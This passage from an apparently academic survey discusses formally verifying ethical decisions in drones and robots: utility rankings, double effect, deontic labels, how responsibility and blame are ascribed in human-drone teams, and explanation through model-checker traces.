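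One test checked the engine on its own, without any surroundings. The checker gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falling, the robot falling, a human colliding and the robot colliding. That makes 16 combinations per action, or 65,536 for all four. The test proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, then it predicts the same for every other action.

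In an earlier test, a robot with this engine shared a five-by-five grid with two simulated humans. The grid had a hole in the middle, and at each step each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards it. A proof showed that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in. But the probabilistic checker PRISM calculated that the second human fell in 71.8 per cent of the time.

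The engine had applied its priorities correctly throughout. Nobody was in danger at the start, so the robot moved to the far corner, as close to its goal as it could safely get. By the time the second human was in danger, the hole was between that human and the robot. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine simulates a single action and can't foresee that a harmless move will leave only bad ones. A proof that each choice is the best one available therefore doesn't show how often the available choices will be bad. For that, a certifier needs a property about the people, such as "no human falls into the hole", which the researchers could not prove.

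*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes the successor system, which ran on real robots, with one of them playing the human. Its planner proposes up to three points where the robot could intercept someone walking towards danger, so the ethical component can start a rescue as well as veto a bad plan. The earlier system combined its predictions into a single score, which is hard for people to follow and hard to model-check because it can take so many values. The successor instead compares tasks two at a time under Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and the robot's own survival third.

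Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and say they are not a viable code of machine ethics. Dennis and Fisher report that the checker gave the component two or three tasks with every possible pattern of comparisons. The component selected a task violating the third law, for example, only if all the others violated the first or second. It therefore obeyed the code, but Dennis and Fisher add that the check did not show whether the preferences matched those of the people affected.

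Pairwise comparison can also fail to produce an answer. If task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1, no task is best and the rule for choosing one does not apply. The robot is then in the same position as the drone under do-no-harm.

### The house that would not evacuate

The drone study adapted its two principles from HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agent"), a software library that builds a causal model of each action's consequences and supports several ethical theories. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) explains that HERA uses model checking to make the decision itself. It expresses a principle as a formula and rejects any action whose model makes the formula false.

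One of its theories is the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. It distinguishes harm that is a means to an end from harm that is a side effect, a difference that the drone study's definition cannot express. In the version that Dennis and Fisher give, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

- the action itself does not have negative utility;
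- none of its intended consequences has negative utility;
- at least one intended consequence has positive utility;
- no negative consequence is a cause of a positive one;
- the utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

A consequence x counts as a cause of y if both happen and y would not have happened without x.

Dennis and Fisher tried this on a smart home that has to respond to a fire at night. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can leave only if they can see, and they are safe only if they leave. Safety has a utility of 10, and having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity. Doing both gives a total of 9, so a utilitarian system would turn on the lights and evacuate everyone.

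The double-effect system rules out the plan under its fourth condition, because the lights being on has negative utility and is a cause of the people's safety. In the example as printed, the plan also breaks the second condition, because the lights being on is an intended consequence of switching them on. Evacuating in the dark saves nobody, so its total utility is zero and it fails the last condition. None of the four options is permissible, so the people remain in the burning house.

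The researchers had not meant this and could not at first agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect of the rescue, not a means to it. That may not be enough in the printed example. The intended result of the evacuation is that people leave the house, but only their safety has a value. If every consequence without a listed utility counts as zero, no intended consequence is positive, and the engineer would also have to list safety as an intended consequence.

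Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that approval by the people affected cannot replace verification. Each line of the model looks like common sense, and a householder would probably approve it. Checking the implementation would not help either, because the program applied double effect correctly. The scenario property that matters, which they tried to verify, is that the system always evacuates in a fire, day or night.

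### Obligations, permissions and prohibitions

Deontic logic has operators for what an agent must, may and must not do, and it can label an action as forbidden without weighing its consequences. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) notes that the 2016 ethical policies come close to deontic logic, since their operator for "it is unethical to let this happen" resembles an obligation.

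Deontic logics and ethical policies differ in how they deal with a broken rule. Some deontic logics include contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after an agent has violated another obligation. For example, a drone must not fly over a crowd, but if it does, it must stay high. In an ethical policy, as Dennis and colleagues explain, all the principles are in force at once, and their ranking determines which takes precedence.

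In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) combined deontic labels with model checking for an unmanned aircraft that has to taxi past obstacles and take off. They labelled the actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, turning right at a certain distance is forbidden if an obstacle is there. Their algorithm deletes every step that leads to a forbidden action and makes the aircraft stay where it is instead. With 40 obstacles, the model checker NuSMV answered each of six queries in under 0.12 seconds.

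The speed is encouraging, but the queries test little that is ethical. One checks whether some path leads to take-off, and another whether the aircraft can stop. The algorithm removes forbidden steps before the check, so a query about forbidden actions would pass by construction. If someone had labelled the wrong turn as forbidden by mistake, the model would contain only "ethical" actions, yet the aircraft could still drive into a building. Drechsler and Plump (2026) report in *Formal Raising* that Ghosh and Smith have since extended the approach to changing surroundings and several agents.

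Labels also don't settle how to treat an action that nobody labelled. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) describes two defaults. Under a permissive default, everything that isn't forbidden is acceptable. Under a restrictive one, only actions that are explicitly permitted or obligatory are acceptable. Suppose the drone could come down in a reservoir and no rule mentions water. The permissive default allows this even if the reservoir supplies a town, while the restrictive default forbids it even if the only other place to land is a playground. Choosing a default is therefore an ethical decision, and the specification should state it so that a certifier can see it.

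Rules can also contradict each other, and automatic checking helps to find these conflicts. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) presents a framework that checks such rules for consistency and verifies an agent against them. A checker can find a conflict between "always report a casualty's position" and "never transmit personal data" even if nobody has decided which rule should prevail.

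### Objections to the ranking

All these methods require someone to answer the moral question first. The checker takes a set of utilities, ranks or labels as given, and the proof is only as good as those inputs. The researchers mostly accept this. Dennis and colleagues write that their engine presumes that others have already chosen suitable priorities, and Drechsler and Plump describe their guarantees as relative to the chosen specification and world model.

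Abeywickrama and Ramchurn recognise that an engineer who sets utilities may be biased, but reply that the engineer would only draw comparisons from codes of conduct or safety regulations, such as a published code for humanitarian drones. This is a good reply for the clear cases, since any such code will give priority to people. It is weaker for the other comparisons, such as whether harming a herd of cattle is worse than cutting off a village's electricity.

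Careful researchers can differ even on simpler points, such as whether damage to an aircraft is worse than damage to property. The general policy in the 2013 paper ranks damage to the aircraft as worse, but its brake-failure scenario ranks damage to airport hardware as worse. A drone that could save itself by wrecking someone's shed should therefore do so under the general policy, but not under the scenario's ranking.

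In the drone study, the engineer who enters the utilities also inspects the results to judge whether the model has resolved a dilemma correctly. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn say that this may not be the best solution and that the field needs a strong metric. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one candidate, an "ethical Turing test" that a machine passes if a significant number of its answers match those of an ethicist. This at least adds a second opinion, but a drone could agree with the ethicist about cars, fields and cattle and still be wrong about the stadium. A certifier would therefore want to see which answers differed as well as how many.

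Abeywickrama and Ramchurn allow only one consequence per action because, they say, this simplifies the modelling, their scenarios don't need more, and MCMAS currently allows only one. They plan to extend the approach. An engineer can already treat a combination, such as "wrecks a car and blocks an ambulance", as a single consequence with its own number. But that number hides the separate judgements behind it, and ten possible effects would give 1,024 combinations to score.

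They also assume that the designers can analyse every situation in advance, and suggest reinforcement learning for cases where the consequences are unknown. They leave the question of how to verify dilemmas that arise during operation to further research. Ethan has a milder form of the same limitation. Its planner can produce new plans, but its designers must know every context beforehand, and the aircraft can be in only one context at a time. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an enforcement program that monitors the system during operation. When behaviour may be becoming unacceptable, the program triggers corrective actions that lead back to an acceptable state. This can work even when the problem arises in an unforeseen way, but the program will detect the problem only if its model includes the relevant features.

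Ethical theories give different answers even with perfect information. For the three landing places, the utilitarian principle and a ranked policy both select the field. Do-no-harm permits none of them, and double effect also permits none because no landing has a positive total. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn judge actions by their consequences because they found this the most relevant approach and because it suits MCMAS and its language. Suiting the tool is an understandable reason in an engineering project, but it would not matter to a regulator deciding how drones should treat people. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn suggest that future versions could add lists of permitted or virtuous actions for each state.

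Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects to such lists because they assume people can write down all their moral intuitions and because they ignore an agent's purpose in acting. His logic formalises Kant's test of whether an agent could will its reason for acting as a universal law. In three cases from Kant's ethics, it evaluated actions without built-in moral rules, though it needed enough factual background knowledge. If this works more widely, engineers could stop ranking harms by hand, but a certifier would still have to accept Kant's test over the alternatives.

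Drechsler and Plump make the disagreement visible but don't resolve it. Their program compares actions by the number of rules they break at each level of priority, starting from the top. It reports a tie instead of choosing arbitrarily, so that a person can decide or add a rule. They also allow hard rules, which override all the others. In their illustrative table, protecting life has the highest priority among the ordinary rules, at 100, and non-discrimination is a hard rule. So if one action discriminates and the only alternative endangers someone's life, the program chooses to endanger the life. Drechsler and Plump stress that the table is only an example. Some people would defend that result, and others would want to change the table.

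## Responsibility: from a permitted act to someone who answers for it

Suppose the engineers and the regulator agree on a ranking of harms, MCMAS proves that the drone follows it, and the drone crashes in a place its principle permits. If the crash injures someone, the family will want to know who answers for it, and they can't learn that from a proof that the act was permissible.

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* uses "responsible" to mean safe, controllable, trustworthy and ethical, all of which describe how a team behaves. The paper gives separate formulae for safety, control and ethics, but not for trustworthiness. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn mention research on who is accountable when a team fails, and describe their own goal as broader.

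Their definition is a reasonable account of good conduct, but it isn't enough if "responsible" should also mean that somebody answers for the result. A team can behave well throughout and still hurt someone because a fact never reached the right person, while a reckless team may be clear about who answers for the result.

### Five questions after an accident

In *Collective Responsibility in Multiagent Settings*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) treat responsibility as a relation between an agent or group and a state of affairs. They imagine a red and a blue vehicle at a crossing without traffic lights. Neither can guarantee alone that both get across, but together they can if one goes first. If they crash, each is responsible in the sense that it could have stayed out of the crossing. But the red vehicle may not be blameworthy if it couldn't judge the blue one's speed.

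| Kind of responsibility | Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| For a future task | Who can make sure that this happens? | Abilities |
| Causal | Whose act made the difference? | What happened, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Blameworthiness | Who could have prevented it and knew enough to do so? | Abilities and knowledge |
| Accountability | Who had the task, could have done it, and didn't? | Abilities and a record of who had which task |
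| Legal liability | Who must pay or face a penalty? | The law |

A model can include agents' abilities and, in a limited sense, their knowledge, but the task record and the law have to come from outside it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues therefore list responsibility gaps and liability gaps separately.

### A crash site the commander couldn't see

The definitions give different results in the following case. A failing drone can reach only the team's hangar or the public car park. A mechanic is working in the hangar, and the car park contains cars but no people. The drone's heat camera has detected the mechanic, but the engineers never connected that camera to the utilities, so the drone proposes the hangar. Its program allows but doesn't require it to attach the heat reading to its request, and it sends only the name of the site. The silver commander, who can't see either site, authorises the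 crash. The drone has to obey, and the crash injures the mechanic.

In the drone study's version of this dilemma, the commander may know something that the drone doesn't. Here it is the other way round.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome came to depending on one act. If an act is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

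1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If the act is not a cause, the degree is 0.

If a candidate wins an election with all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so the six winning voters each have a degree of 1 and the five losing voters have 0. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

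Responsibility is divided differently among safeguards than among unanimous voters. Suppose a drone has three independent safeguards, any one of which is enough to protect it. When all three work, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the safe flight. When all three fail, each failure has a degree of 1 for the accident, because any one safeguard could have prevented it. So having many parties involved doesn't by itself make each one's responsibility small.

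In the hangar case, the commander's authorisation has a degree of 1, since a rejection would have sent the drone to the car park. The drone's silence also has a degree of 1 if the commander would have rejected the hangar after seeing the heat reading, but 0 if the commander would have authorised it anyway. The verdict on the drone therefore depends on information that no flight log contains, namely how the commander would have reacted to a message the drone never sent.

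Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the commander thought there was a 10 per cent chance of someone being in the hangar and a 60 per cent chance of someone being in the car park. Authorising the hangar then carries a degree of blame of 0.1, and on those beliefs it was the better choice. Suppose also that the heat reading made a person in the hangar 95 per cent likely, and that reporting it had an 80 per cent chance of changing the commander's decision. The drone's degree of blame for not reporting the reading is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

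A court could assign the commander a much higher degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing of its well-documented danger to people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if judged by what the doctor believed, but a lawyer would argue for judging it by what the doctor should have known. The same argument would apply to the commander if a staff rota at the base station listed the mechanic's shift. Somebody has to choose which set of beliefs to use, because the formula works with either.

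The figure of 0.76 is also not a moral judgment of the drone, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which they consider necessary for moral questions.

### The power to have prevented it

Another family of definitions starts from strategic ability. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In the notation of ATL, some state of the run has to satisfy

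⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G not injured

This formula is true of the commander at the moment of decision, because rejecting the hangar would have protected the mechanic. It is never true of the drone, because the commander could have ignored the heat reading even if the drone had sent it. So this definition applies only to the commander, although the drone had the vital information.

The idea behind it is that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) point out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt constructed counterexamples to this principle, although his 1969 paper is the usual reference for it.

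Naumov and Tao also note that an ability may be useless to someone who can't recognise it, like the commander who had to guess a drone's radio channel. The silver commander has the same problem. Rejecting the hangar is right if the mechanic is there and wrong if someone is in the car park instead, but the commander can't tell which is the case from the base station. So the commander has no usable strategy (a uniform strategy, in this literature) for preventing an injury.

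Neither the commander nor the drone alone had a uniform strategy for avoiding the outcome, but the pair did, because the drone could send the reading and the commander could act on it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues count a group as blameworthy only if it had such a strategy and is responsible, which requires that no smaller part of the group could have prevented the outcome. Read strictly, this leaves nobody to blame. The commander had the power to prevent the outcome alone, so the pair isn't minimal, but the commander lacked the knowledge to be blameworthy alone. If the test for minimality considers only uniform strategies, the pair is blameworthy.

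Adding a button to the commander's screen for requesting the heat picture would change the answer, provided the drone had to reply truthfully and in time. The commander would then have a usable strategy of asking before deciding, and would be blameworthy for not pressing the button.

### A veto that opens a gap

An engineer might respond to the accident by giving the drone a veto, so that it can choose the car park even after the commander has authorised the hangar. The next table shows who, acting alone, could have prevented an injury, assuming that everyone can see where the people are.

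| What happens | Without the veto | With the veto |
|---|---|---|
| The drone hits the hangar and injures someone there | Commander | Commander and drone |
| The commander rejects the hangar, and the drone injures someone in the car park | Commander | Nobody |
| The drone vetoes the hangar and injures someone in the car park | Can't happen | Drone |

The veto lets the commander, as well as the drone, protect people in the hangar. But it also creates a gap in responsibility when the commander rejects the hangar, because the drone can't use the hangar without permission, and the commander can't guarantee that the drone would use it even with permission.

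Naumov and Tao prove that this is a general problem. For yes-or-no decisions with perfect information, a procedure has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that on every path some agent at some point can guarantee either outcome. The launch procedure for American Minuteman missiles is not an elected dictatorship, because two officers must turn their keys together after the president's order. All three people are responsible for a launch, but nobody is responsible if the missiles stay in their silos. That gap seems acceptable for a nuclear weapon, where the dangerous mistake is to launch, but a crashing drone has no such safe default.

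Mohsen and Naumov require that, for every harmful outcome, at least k agents could each have prevented it. They call this peer k-oversight. If any distribution of the decisions achieves it, then a distribution among just k agents does too, and their algorithm finds a suitable one in polynomial time. In one example, three factories beside three lakes choose in turn where to dump waste. Some sequences of choices kill the fish even though no factory could have prevented this alone. If one company controls the last two factories, there is always an agent who could have prevented the harm. The algorithm treats all agents alike, so in a drone team it may achieve oversight by giving the decisive power to a program.

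### Whose task was it?

Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, define accountability for an unfulfilled task. A team is weakly accountable if

- the task is undone at the state where it was due;
- the team had the task and was expected to finish it by then;
- at some point after receiving the task, the team had a strategy for completing it.

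A weakly accountable team is accountable if no smaller team inside it is also weakly accountable. The algorithm works backwards through the recorded run and uses ATL model checking at each state to test whether the team could still do the task. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the record, the number of teams with the task, and the sizes of the model and the formula.

In the hangar case, accountability depends on the task list. If the drone had the task of reporting people at a proposed crash site, it is accountable for the missing report. If the commander had the task of choosing a site where nobody would be hurt, the commander is accountable, since the method assumes perfect information. If the service gave neither task to anyone, nobody is accountable.

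The method also divides accountability within teams. In one example, a project needs six units of vaccine. Agent 1 can deliver five, agent 2 three and agent 3 two. The organisers give the task to two teams, one made up of agents 1 and 2 and the other of agents 1 and 3. If no vaccine arrives, each team receives half of the accountability and splits it equally between its members, so agent 1 gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each.

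These shares depend on who had the task, not on what each agent did. If agent 1 turned up with five units and the other two stayed at home, agent 1 would still get the largest share. Similarly, if the drone and the commander jointly had the task of avoiding injuries, each would get half, regardless of which one withheld the heat reading. The shares show where a plan concentrates accountability, but a disciplinary hearing would also require evidence of what each agent did.

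### Shares when chance plays a part

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) takes account of both conduct and luck. Two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

The calculation holds some cars to what they actually did and lets the others do their best to avoid a crash.

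| Cars held to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Each car's responsibility is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the probability over every order in which the cars could join the list. Car 1 adds 0.48 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, which averages 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, which averages 0.24. Car 1 bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. The two values sum to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that even perfect conduct would have left.

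In the hangar case, the method assigns the drone and the commander half the responsibility each if the commander would have heeded the heat reading. If the commander would have authorised the crash regardless, the commander bears all of it. The commander's ignorance makes no difference, because the method measures contributions, not knowledge. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

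| Definition | Commander | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 if the commander would have heeded the reading, otherwise 0 |
| Degree of blame, with the figures above | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Power to prevent the injury | Yes | No |
| Power and the knowledge to use it | Only with the drone | Only with the commander |
| Accountability | If choosing a safe site was the commander's task | If reporting people was the drone's task |
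| Share by Shapley value | 1/2 or 1 | 1/2 or 0 |

The engineer who made the heat reading optional appears nowhere in this table, because the engineer is not an agent in the model.

Agents can also use such measures before they act. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, show that certain strategies for minimising regret also minimise an agent's expected degree of responsibility. On Naumov and Tao's definition, an agent can't always avoid responsibility by passing a decision to somebody else. A dean who could have decided alone but hands the question to a committee remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. Likewise, a drone that could have chosen the car park by itself would remain responsible if it asked somebody else to choose.

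### Can a mixed group leave nobody culpable?

The gap behind the veto comes from the way the team divides its decisions. Philosophers also worry about a gap that no redistribution of power would close, because the agent that acted may not be the kind of thing that anyone can fairly blame. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, extends this worry to groups of people and AI agents. His argument runs roughly as follows:

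1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. This is why a dog that dirties a carpet is not guilty of anything.
2. AI systems, at least now and in the near future, have no such grasp.
3. A group grasps moral matters through its members, so a mixed group depends on its people for this.
4. A group is culpable for a particular action only if it could bring its moral grasp to bear on that action.
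5. It can do this only if people play an appropriate role in bringing the action about.
6. In many mixed groups, people may not play that role.

It follows that mixed groups may often not be culpable, however badly they act.

When many people contribute to a harm, each one's culpability may be small beside it. Storrs-Fox makes this point against the obvious reply, which is to blame the individual people, and cites the scandal over infected blood in Britain's National Health Service, where thousands of patients received contaminated products. The point is right about some cases, but the failed safeguards show that it needn't hold in all of them.

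One could also blame the human members as a separate group. Storrs-Fox replies that they may not form a group, any more than a company's left-handed employees do, because they coordinate only through the larger group. This reply is weaker for drone teams, because the commanders belong to an emergency service that had its own goals and chain of command before it bought any drones.

Other philosophers reject the premise about AI systems. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List tentatively argues that such systems, like companies, could be responsible moral agents under certain conditions. Others deny that there is any gap, because people can be responsible indirectly, as the engineer may be for leaving the heat reading optional. Some even think the problem is that too many parties are responsible, which makes it hard in practice to deal with them all.

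The fifth premise matters most for certification. The human commander authorised the crash into the hangar, but it is doubtful that this role was appropriate, because the commander couldn't weigh the safety of a mechanic whom the drone hadn't mentioned. Storrs-Fox leaves open which roles people must fill, but a person who decides presumably needs the relevant facts that the team already has.

### What to put in the file

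A model checker can test that condition:

AG ((commander decides and K(drone, person in hangar)) → K(commander, person in hangar))

In the hangar team this is false, and the counterexample is a run in which the drone leaves out the reading. Requiring the drone to include the reading would repair the model, provided the message arrives before the decision. The certifier could also ask for a table showing who could have prevented each harmful outcome, alone or with others, and whether they had a usable strategy. The drone study's authorisation formulae would not produce such a table, since they require only that the drone asks, the commander answers and the drone obeys.

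The emergency service, the regulator and the courts have to supply the task list, decide what a competent commander should have known, and determine who compensates the mechanic, because the checker can't. For example, the service might make the silver commander answerable for every authorised crash. The checker could then test whether the modelled commander has the power and the information to prevent the injuries the real commander would have to answer for.

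## Explainability: whether a trace explains a decision

After the crash into the hangar, the mechanic, the silver commander and the accident investigators will want to know why the drone proposed that site. Deciding who is responsible for the injury doesn't tell them. In *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, Abeywickrama and Ramchurn aim to produce explanations as well as proofs. They get the explanations from MCMAS's counterexamples and step-by-step simulation. Both give a trace, which is a sequence of states with the values of the variables at each step.

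These explanations are for the engineer who builds the model. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge that end users would benefit more from natural-language answers to why-questions, which they leave to future work.

### What the engineer sees

When the engineer steps the model through an ethical dilemma, the explanation has four parts: the permitted actions, the refused actions, the reasons for refusal and the ethical principle applied. For the drone with three landing places and utilities of −1, −3 and −10, it would look like this:

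| Part | Under the utilitarian principle | Under do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Field | Nothing |
| Refused | Parked cars, people | Field, parked cars, people |
| Reason for refusal | −3 and −10 are lower than −1 | All three utilities are negative |
| Principle | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm |

In a dilemma about control, the explanation gives only the reason for the refusal, for example that the drone is avoiding an intruder.

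An explanation in this format can expose the swapped utilities that formulae 9 and 10 do not detect, because readers would see crashing into people listed as the permitted action.

However, the only reasons the trace gives are utility values. When the study's drone loses its radio link, one of its options is to wait for the link to return. The model ranks this below a crash that damages only the drone, which is surprising because waiting sounds harmless. The trace would explain the refusal to wait only by that option's lower utility. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn give a better reason in their article, which is that this wait has already gone on too long and that a drone whose position nobody knows is a danger to others. A reader of the trace would not see that reason.

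### A refusal that counts as a violation

The study's published counterexample is a run in which the silver commander refuses to let the drone crash into the hangar. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn give only the name of the failed formula, and the name suggests that the formula requires the commander to authorise the crash. It can't be formula 14, because that accepts either answer, or formula 15, because that applies only after the commander has agreed.

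A counterexample shows that the model does not satisfy the formula, but the engineer has to work out which one to change. In this case there are at least three possibilities.

| What the engineer concludes | What the engineer changes |
|---|---|
| The team's design is wrong, because a commander should not be able to refuse | The design, and the model with it |
| The model is wrong, because real commanders have no way to refuse | The model only |
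| The formula is wrong, because it requires consent when it should require that no crash into the hangar happens without consent | The formula only |

The trace is the same in all three cases. Here the error is in the formula, but the engineer can only know that by understanding why the commander has a say.

The formula may instead have been meant as a question. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use counterexamples to find out why an action is not permitted, so an engineer might ask whether the commander always authorises the crash, expecting the answer "no" and wanting to see the run that shows it. On this reading, the run does explain why the drone avoided the hangar. This is a sensible way to use the tool, but the output still records a failed formula, and a certifier who didn't know it was meant as a question could count the commander's proper use of authority as a defect.

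### No trace for a rule that holds

Suppose the engineers prove that the drone never grants manual control in an emergency. Because no run breaks this rule, the checker returns "true" without a counterexample. But a commander whose request the drone has just refused under that rule may well want an explanation.

The engineer can get a run by asking a different question, such as whether a request can ever arrive during an emergency. Some tools do something similar automatically. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes IBM's commercial model checker RuleBase PE, which supplies a "witness" trace, a single example of the rule at work, when a formula passes. But a single run can't show why no run breaks the rule, because that depends on the protocols and evolution functions of all the agents together.

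For formulae that begin with E ("on at least one path"), the checker can print a run as an explanation only when the formula is true. For "EF at base", this is a run in which the drone gets home. If the formula is false, the explanation is that no such run exists, so the checker has nothing to print.

### What people want when they ask why

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences on how people explain things to one another. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn summarise four of its findings:

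- explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened and not another;
- people select a few causes from many, and their selection is biased;
- causes matter more to them than probabilities;
- explanations are social, and can form part of a conversation.

The four-part explanation does fairly well on contrast because it lists the refused actions beside the permitted ones. A commander who asks why the hangar and not the car park at least gets a comparison. A counterexample alone contrasts the run only with the formula, which the commander may never have seen.

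The biggest weakness of traces as explanations is that they include too much irrelevant detail. Every joint state in the drone model combines the local states of 11 agents, most of which have nothing to do with the decision in question. A trace also lists events in order without showing which caused which, so a reader may mistake the event just before the crash for its cause.

Simulation is somewhat like a conversation, because the engineer can go back and choose a different next step. But Jentzsch, Hoehn and Hochgeschwender (2019) argue in *Conversational Interface for XAI* that the end user, not the programmer, should decide which aspects of a system's behaviour need explaining. In the drone study, the engineer decides this when writing the model.

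### Red dots on a trace

Beer and colleagues worked on selecting the parts of a trace that explain a failure. Their users were engineers who checked hardware that other people had designed and wanted to know where on a long trace the formula had failed. RuleBase PE marks the values responsible for the failure with red dots.

The definition of a cause comes from the idea in philosophy that A caused B if B would not have happened without A, but it also allows for overlapping causes. A value at some step is a cause of the failure if changing it would stop the formula from failing, either by itself or together with changes to other values that would not stop the failure on their own.

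The original team of one drone and one commander provides a short example. The requirement is that manual control never coincides with avoidance.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone avoiding | no | no | yes ● | yes | no |
| Commander requesting | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Manual control | no | no | yes ● | yes | yes |

The method marks two of the 15 values with a dot. Changing either would remove the failure at step 3. The same failure occurs at step 4, but the method marks values only for the first failure, which Beer and colleagues consider usually the most interesting.

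The definition above allows for overlapping causes, which matters when several things go wrong together. Suppose a drone must always have a working link, a charged battery and good visibility, and it loses all three in the same step. Restoring only one would not prevent the failure, so none of the losses counts as a cause under a simple test of whether the failure would have happened anyway. Under the definition above, each loss is a cause because it would have made the difference if the other two conditions had been met.

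Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so it may take very long on a large trace. RuleBase PE therefore uses an approximation whose running time grows linearly with trace length and formula size. Beer and colleagues report that it finds the exact set in most practical cases, but they show a small formula for which it adds one dot too many. They also write that the dots substantially speed up understanding, but they base this on experience and not on measurements of users.

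The dots explain why the formula fails on the trace, but they don't fully explain what the team did. The commander's request at step 2 has no dot, because the formula doesn't mention requests. The method changes values in the table without running the model again, so even if it deleted the request, the commander would still be in manual control at step 3. The engineer has to go back to the model to discover that the commander took over at the same instant as the drone swerved. Beer and colleagues intend the dots as a starting point for that work.

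### What guaranteed the result, and what would have changed it

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) distinguishes two correct ways to explain a failure in a recorded run of finite length. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of observations that guarantees the result, whatever else happened in the run. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of observations whose change would reverse the result.

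Their example is a delivery agent that must eventually deliver after every request and must charge in the step after its battery runs low. In one two-step run, a request arrives at each step, the agent never delivers, and the battery is low at step 2. The low battery alone guarantees a violation, because the run ends before the agent can charge. But a full battery alone would not have made the run acceptable, since the requests would still be unmet. The run would have been acceptable with a full battery and either a delivery at step 2, or a delivery at step 1 and no request at step 2.

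If an investigator reported only the sufficient reason, the operator might replace the battery and expect the problem to disappear. The contrastive explanation is closer to what Miller says people want, and it is also more useful to anyone who has to prevent the problem from happening again.

The method also explains why a run obeys a rule. A sufficient reason for obeying the charging rule might be that the battery was never low. An engineer can then see that the rule is vacuously true of this run, which a plain "true" would not show.

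Fionda and colleagues tested a program for this on six sets of real event logs. When it finished within the time limit, a typical sufficient reason contained four to six observations, depending on the log, while a typical contrastive explanation, the kind people prefer, contained 12 to 20. A typical run had between 12 and 177 different sufficient reasons, and one run had 1,087. All are correct and contain nothing superfluous, but a commander can use perhaps one or two, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

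### Answers from beliefs and goals

If a decision-making program has explicit beliefs and goals, its decisions can be explained in those terms. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) adapted a method for debugging such programs so that users could question a robot. Their system, built for Gwendolen, a language for belief-desire-intention agents, records events as the program runs and uses the record to answer why-questions.

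For example, if someone asked why the Executive, the agent in the simulated aircraft, requested the fuel level, the system would trace the request back to the Executive's landing plan. It would answer that the aircraft had landed and that the Executive believed it had been on approach to its destination. *Explainability in Robotics* says such answers must be in ordinary language, because people who are not robotics experts can't read first-order logic.

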